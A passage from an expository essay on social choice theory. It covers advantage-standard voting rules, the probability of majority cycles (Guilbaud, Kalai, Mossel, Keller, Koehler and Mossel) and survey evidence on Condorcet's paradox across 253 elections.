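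Holliday and Kelley argue that these rules preserve what is reasonable about independence. In their advantage-standard model, x's advantage over y depends only on how individuals rank the two. Society prefers x to y only if this advantage exceeds a standard, which can depend on all the other comparisons. The standard cannot be negative, and y's advantage over x is the opposite of x's advantage over y. A change in the other comparisons can therefore remove a strict preference but never reverse it.

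Both rules can use the margin as the advantage. For split cycle, we find the smallest margin in each chain of wins from y to x, and the standard is the largest of these, or zero if there is no such chain. In the three-voter profile, a has an advantage of three over b and the standard is one, so society prefers a to b. In the seven-voter profile, the advantage is one and the standard is three, so society does not prefer a to b. For the covering relation, the standard is zero if every other option that beats x also beats y. Otherwise it equals the number of voters, which no margin can exceed.

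Pairwise independence is the special case in which the standard never changes. Every rule that fits the model satisfies weak independence, but weak independence alone is not sufficient. The model also requires any change in how people rank x against y to have a consistent effect. If the change creates a strict social preference for x over y in one context, it cannot remove one in another. Holliday and Kelley prove that a rule fits the model exactly when it satisfies both weak independence and this requirement.

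The model also explains why a voter who was indifferent among all the options can make a winner x lose by ranking it first under the uncovered set, but not under split cycle. When the voter ranks x first, the advantage of any other option y over x falls by one. Under split cycle, one voter's change can lower the standard for y to defeat x by at most one, so y still cannot defeat x and x still wins. Under the covering relation, the same change can lower the standard from the number of voters to zero, so y can then defeat x despite its smaller advantage.

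## When society must be transitive for most profiles only

So far, each condition on society's preferences has had to hold at every profile. We could instead require full transitivity, as Arrow did, but let it fail at a small share of profiles. Arrow's theorem does not exclude this, because it guarantees only that a non-dictatorial rule satisfying the other axioms violates transitivity at one or more profiles. With three options and no ties, n voters can present 6ⁿ profiles, so for 21 voters that could mean one failure in about 2 × 10¹⁶ profiles.

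Theorists usually measure how often a rule fails by assuming that each voter's ranking has no ties and is drawn independently of the others, with every ranking equally likely. The probability of an event is then the share of profiles at which it happens. The rule satisfies pairwise independence. It also gives a strict preference on every pair, so with three options an intransitive result is always a cycle.

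Some rules almost never produce a cycle. Consider a rule for 21 voters that ranks A or C above the status quo, B, only if every voter prefers it to B, and decides between A and C by majority. This rule satisfies the Pareto principle and has no dictator. A cycle can arise if, for example, everyone prefers A to B but a majority prefers C to A. Only about one profile in 19 million produces a cycle. *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) reports that the probability for n voters is at most 0.471ⁿ.

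However, this rule puts B first in all but about one profile in a million. It is almost the same as a rule that always puts B first, which never produces a cycle but violates the Pareto principle. So the question is whether a rule can almost always avoid cycles without being almost identical to an unacceptable rule that always avoids them.

### How often majority voting fails

With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 profiles give majority voting a cycle, or 5.6 per cent. As the number of voters grows, the probability of avoiding a cycle approaches

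3 arccos(−1/3) / 2π ≈ 0.912.

Guilbaud stated this figure in 1952, and *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2008) credits the first proof to Garman and Kamien.

To derive it, we again describe rankings by three yes-or-no questions (is A above B, is B above C, and is C above A?), where three identical answers mean a cycle. A voter's answers to the first two questions match in two of the six rankings, ABC and CBA, and differ in the other four. If we write yes as +1 and no as −1, the product of these two answers averages −1/3 over the six rankings. The average is the same for any two of the questions.

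In a large electorate, the margins of the three votes approximately follow a joint normal distribution with this same correlation of −1/3. Sheppard's 1899 formula gives a probability of arccos(−1/3)/π, or about 0.608, that two such margins have opposite signs. Exactly two of the three pairs of answers differ if there is no cycle, and none differ if there is one. The expected number of differing pairs is therefore twice the probability of avoiding a cycle. This expected number also equals 3 × 0.608, so the probability of avoiding a cycle is about 0.912.

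### Kalai's formula

Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*, found a formula that works for other rules too. Suppose a rule applies the same function f to the voters' answers to each question, as every neutral rule does. We can write f as a polynomial in the n answers, called its Fourier expansion. For majority voting with three voters, the polynomial is

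f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Let Wₖ be the sum of the squared coefficients on products of k votes. These weights always add up to one. Here W₁ is 3/4 and W₃ is 1/4.

If society's three answers are a, b and c, the expression 3/4 − (ab + bc + ca)/4 equals 0 when they form a cycle and 1 otherwise. We therefore only need the average product of society's answers to two questions. Since a single voter's two answers have an average product of −1/3 and voters are independent, a product of k votes contributes its squared coefficient times (−1/3)ᵏ. Products of different sets of votes contribute nothing. The probability of avoiding a cycle is therefore

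3/4 − (3/4)W₀ + (1/4)W₁ − (1/12)W₂ + (1/36)W₃ − ...

For three-voter majority, this gives 3/4 + 3/16 + 1/144 = 17/18, which matches the count of 12 cycles in 216 profiles.

The formula also proves Arrow's theorem for these rules. The probability equals one only if all the weight is in W₁, which makes f a linear combination of the individual votes. Changing one vote then changes f by twice that vote's coefficient. Since f is always +1 or −1, each coefficient must be 0, +1 or −1. The squares of the coefficients add up to one, so exactly one coefficient is nonzero. The voter with that coefficient is a dictator or an inverse dictator.

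If society is transitive at nearly all profiles, the result is nearly the same. Weight on W₃ produces fewer cycles than weight anywhere else except W₁, so a rule with cycles at a share ε of profiles must have W₁ of at least 1 − 9ε/2. With cycles at 1 per cent of profiles, for example, W₁ is at least 95.5 per cent. A theorem of Ehud Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor then implies that f agrees with one voter, or with the opposite of one voter, except at a small share of profiles. For small ε, this share is at most about half of 1 − W₁.

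Kalai also bounded the probability of a transitive outcome under a neutral rule that treats voters equally. If all voters have the same coefficient, W₁ cannot exceed its value under majority voting, which approaches 2/π in large electorates. Putting the remaining weight in W₃ gives an upper bound of about 0.9192, so cycles occur in at least about 8.08 per cent of profiles, the figure that Keller (2009) quotes in *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions*. This equality condition is weak enough to include a federation of equal-sized states, where majorities in most states decide.

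A later theorem, "Majority Is Stablest", closes the gap between 0.9192 and 0.912 for functions f under which every voter's influence (the probability that changing their vote changes the result) becomes negligible as the electorate grows. As O'Donnell explains, no such f can avoid cycles noticeably more often than majority voting does.

### Rules that favour some options

Neutrality excludes the rule that protects B. Without neutrality, each pair of options may have its own function, and the rules that always avoid cycles are those with the fixed blocks of options described in the discussion of Wilson's theorem.

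In *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, Mossel (2009) proved that if a pairwise independent rule is transitive with probability close enough to one, it must be close to a rule that is always transitive. The distance between two rules is the share of profiles at which they disagree about at least one pair. Keller then proved a much stronger bound. In the table, k is the number of options and C is a positive constant that differs between rows but does not depend on the number of voters.

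| Theorem | Rules covered | Probability of an intransitive result | Distance from an always-transitive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai | Three options, each equally likely to win any pair | Below ε | Below Cε |
| Mossel | Any number of options | Below exp(−C/ε²¹) | Below k²ε |
| Keller | Any number of options | At most C(ε/k²)³ | At most ε |

In Kalai's case, the nearby rule must be a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship. In the other two, it may instead impose some preferences.

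The factor k² appears because the general proof works with three options at a time, and small departures from an always-transitive rule can add up across all the pairs of options. To guarantee the same distance under Keller's theorem, the probability of an intransitive result must be about 1,400 times smaller with ten options than with three.

Mossel's proof builds on the circle argument used earlier for Wilson's theorem. If one voter has substantial influence on A against B and another on B against C, the probability that both can change those results at the same time does not shrink as the electorate grows. When both can, their rankings can complete a cycle. If no voter has much influence on more than one pair, the rule behaves enough like one based on vote totals for Mossel to prove a lower bound on how often it produces cycles, unless it nearly always puts one option first or last. In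 the remaining case, where a single voter has substantial influence on two or more pairs, Mossel considers each of that voter's six possible rankings separately and shows that either cycles are fairly common or the rule is close to one that never produces them.

Keller's cubic bound can be improved by at most logarithmic factors. Suppose society always ranks B above A. It also ranks B above C unless a very large majority prefers C to B, and C above A unless a very large majority prefers A to C. Each exception has probability ε. A cycle requires both exceptions, so it would have probability ε² if they were independent. But a voter who prefers C to B is less likely to prefer A to C, so the two large majorities rarely occur together, and the probability is closer to ε³.

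This example is possible because society always ranks B above A. Keller also considers a different measure, the smallest distance between the rule for any one pair and a rule that is fixed or dictated by one voter. With this measure, the exponent falls from 3 to about 9/8 for small distances. If no pair is completely fixed or dictated, the probability of a cycle is at least a constant times 0.458ⁿ, so the rule for 21 voters that protected B was close to the best possible.

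These theorems rule out a sequence of acceptable rules whose probability of a cycle tends to zero as electorates grow, but they give almost no numerical guidance. The constant in Keller's proof is e raised to a negative multiple of 2¹⁰'⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁶³. Another theorem of Mossel's gives a more useful bound for small electorates. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) uses it in a form where the probability of a cycle is at least ε³/(36,000n³) for a rule at distance ε with n voters. With 100 voters and a distance of 3 per cent, this lower bound is less than one in a thousand trillion. For majority voting, by contrast, the 8.8 per cent figure is exact in the limit.

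Later work has mainly extended the theorems to other settings. *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) covers groups that answer any fixed set of logically connected yes-or-no questions. If a group's answers are consistent with high enough probability, its procedure must be close to one that is always consistent, though the consistent procedure may need a different function for each question. This general bound is far weaker than Keller's, because the probability of inconsistency must shrink like the reciprocal of a tower of exponentials. Alekseev and Filmus credit Keller with the optimal dependence for Arrow's theorem under uniform preferences.

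### When some rankings are more common

Uniform random preferences are unrealistic because they give no option an advantage on average. Mossel's theorem also holds if voters choose independently from a distribution that makes every ranking possible and as likely as its reverse. If α is the probability of the least likely ranking, the exponent 21 becomes 3 + 1/(2α²), which equals 21 when all six rankings are equally likely and 203 when α is 1/20.

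Alekseev and Filmus note that Mossel's methods work even without this symmetry, provided every ranking has positive probability. But closeness to an always-transitive rule is then a much weaker objection to a rule. Suppose each voter has the ranking A, B, C with probability one half and each of the other five rankings with probability one tenth. On each pair, a voter agrees with the order A, B, C with probability 0.7, so a large electorate deciding by majority almost always ranks the options A, B, C. Since distance now depends on how likely each profile is, majority voting is close to a rule that imposes this ranking. Yet the two rules are very different, because majority voting would follow the voters if their opinions changed.

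### When voters influence one another

All these results assume that voters form their rankings independently. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, drop this assumption by using a model from statistical physics. Profiles become less likely as the average number of pairs on which two voters disagree rises, and a parameter β measures how strongly. At β = 0 voters are independent. With three options and many voters, majority voting avoids a cycle with probability

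(3/2π) arccos(3/(4β − 9)) when β < 3/4.

This is Guilbaud's 0.912 at β = 0, rises to about 0.961 at β = 0.5, and approaches one as β approaches 3/4. When β is above 3/4, the probability of a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. When β is below 3/4, a version of Mossel's theorem still holds, so no pairwise independent rule can make cycles arbitrarily rare without being close to a rule that always avoids them.

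Above 3/4, majority voting offers a real escape from Arrow's result, because enough voters lean towards the same ranking to prevent cycles. No option has a built-in advantage, since the model treats all options alike and each ranking is equally likely to become the majority's. No single voter is in charge either, because individuals still often disagree with the majority.

Agreement within small groups has a much weaker effect. Koehler and Mossel also study pairs of voters who influence only each other. As this influence grows, the probability of avoiding a cycle rises from 0.912 to about 0.929, then falls back to 0.912. Once partners always agree, each pair acts like one independent voter, so the electorate is half as large. The quantitative theorem holds however strongly partners influence each other.

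### Evidence from elections

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for majority cycles in surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale, which the researchers converted into rankings. If each election had three options and preferences were uniformly random, the expected number of elections without a majority winner would be about 22, and more options would raise it.

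They found a majority winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and all but one of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, where the cycle disappeared after they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. To allow for sampling error, they also drew 10,000 new samples from each survey. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no cycle prevented a majority winner in any of these samples. Since Arrow requires more than a winner, they also checked for cycles among the losing options and found them in only four elections.

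One likely reason is that voters tend to judge parties by a few shared political divisions. In the simplest case, parties line up from left to right, and each voter likes a party less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that such preferences, called single-peaked, guarantee that some option is unbeaten by majority vote. Condorcet's profile never occurs in an electorate with only these preferences, so the share of all possible profiles that produce cycles is a poor estimate of how often cycles occur in its elections.

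The survey evidence is limited because it treats each country as one district and ranks last any party that a respondent did not rate, though replacing missing ratings with the median rating made little difference. More importantly, the surveys cover choices among only a few parties or candidates. Legislatures often decide several issues at once, and Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a majority winner then exists only if voters' ideal policies are arranged very symmetrically around it. Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that without such symmetry, majority cycles can extend over the entire set of policies. A legislature that can amend each line of a budget is therefore much more exposed to cycles than an electorate choosing among five parties.
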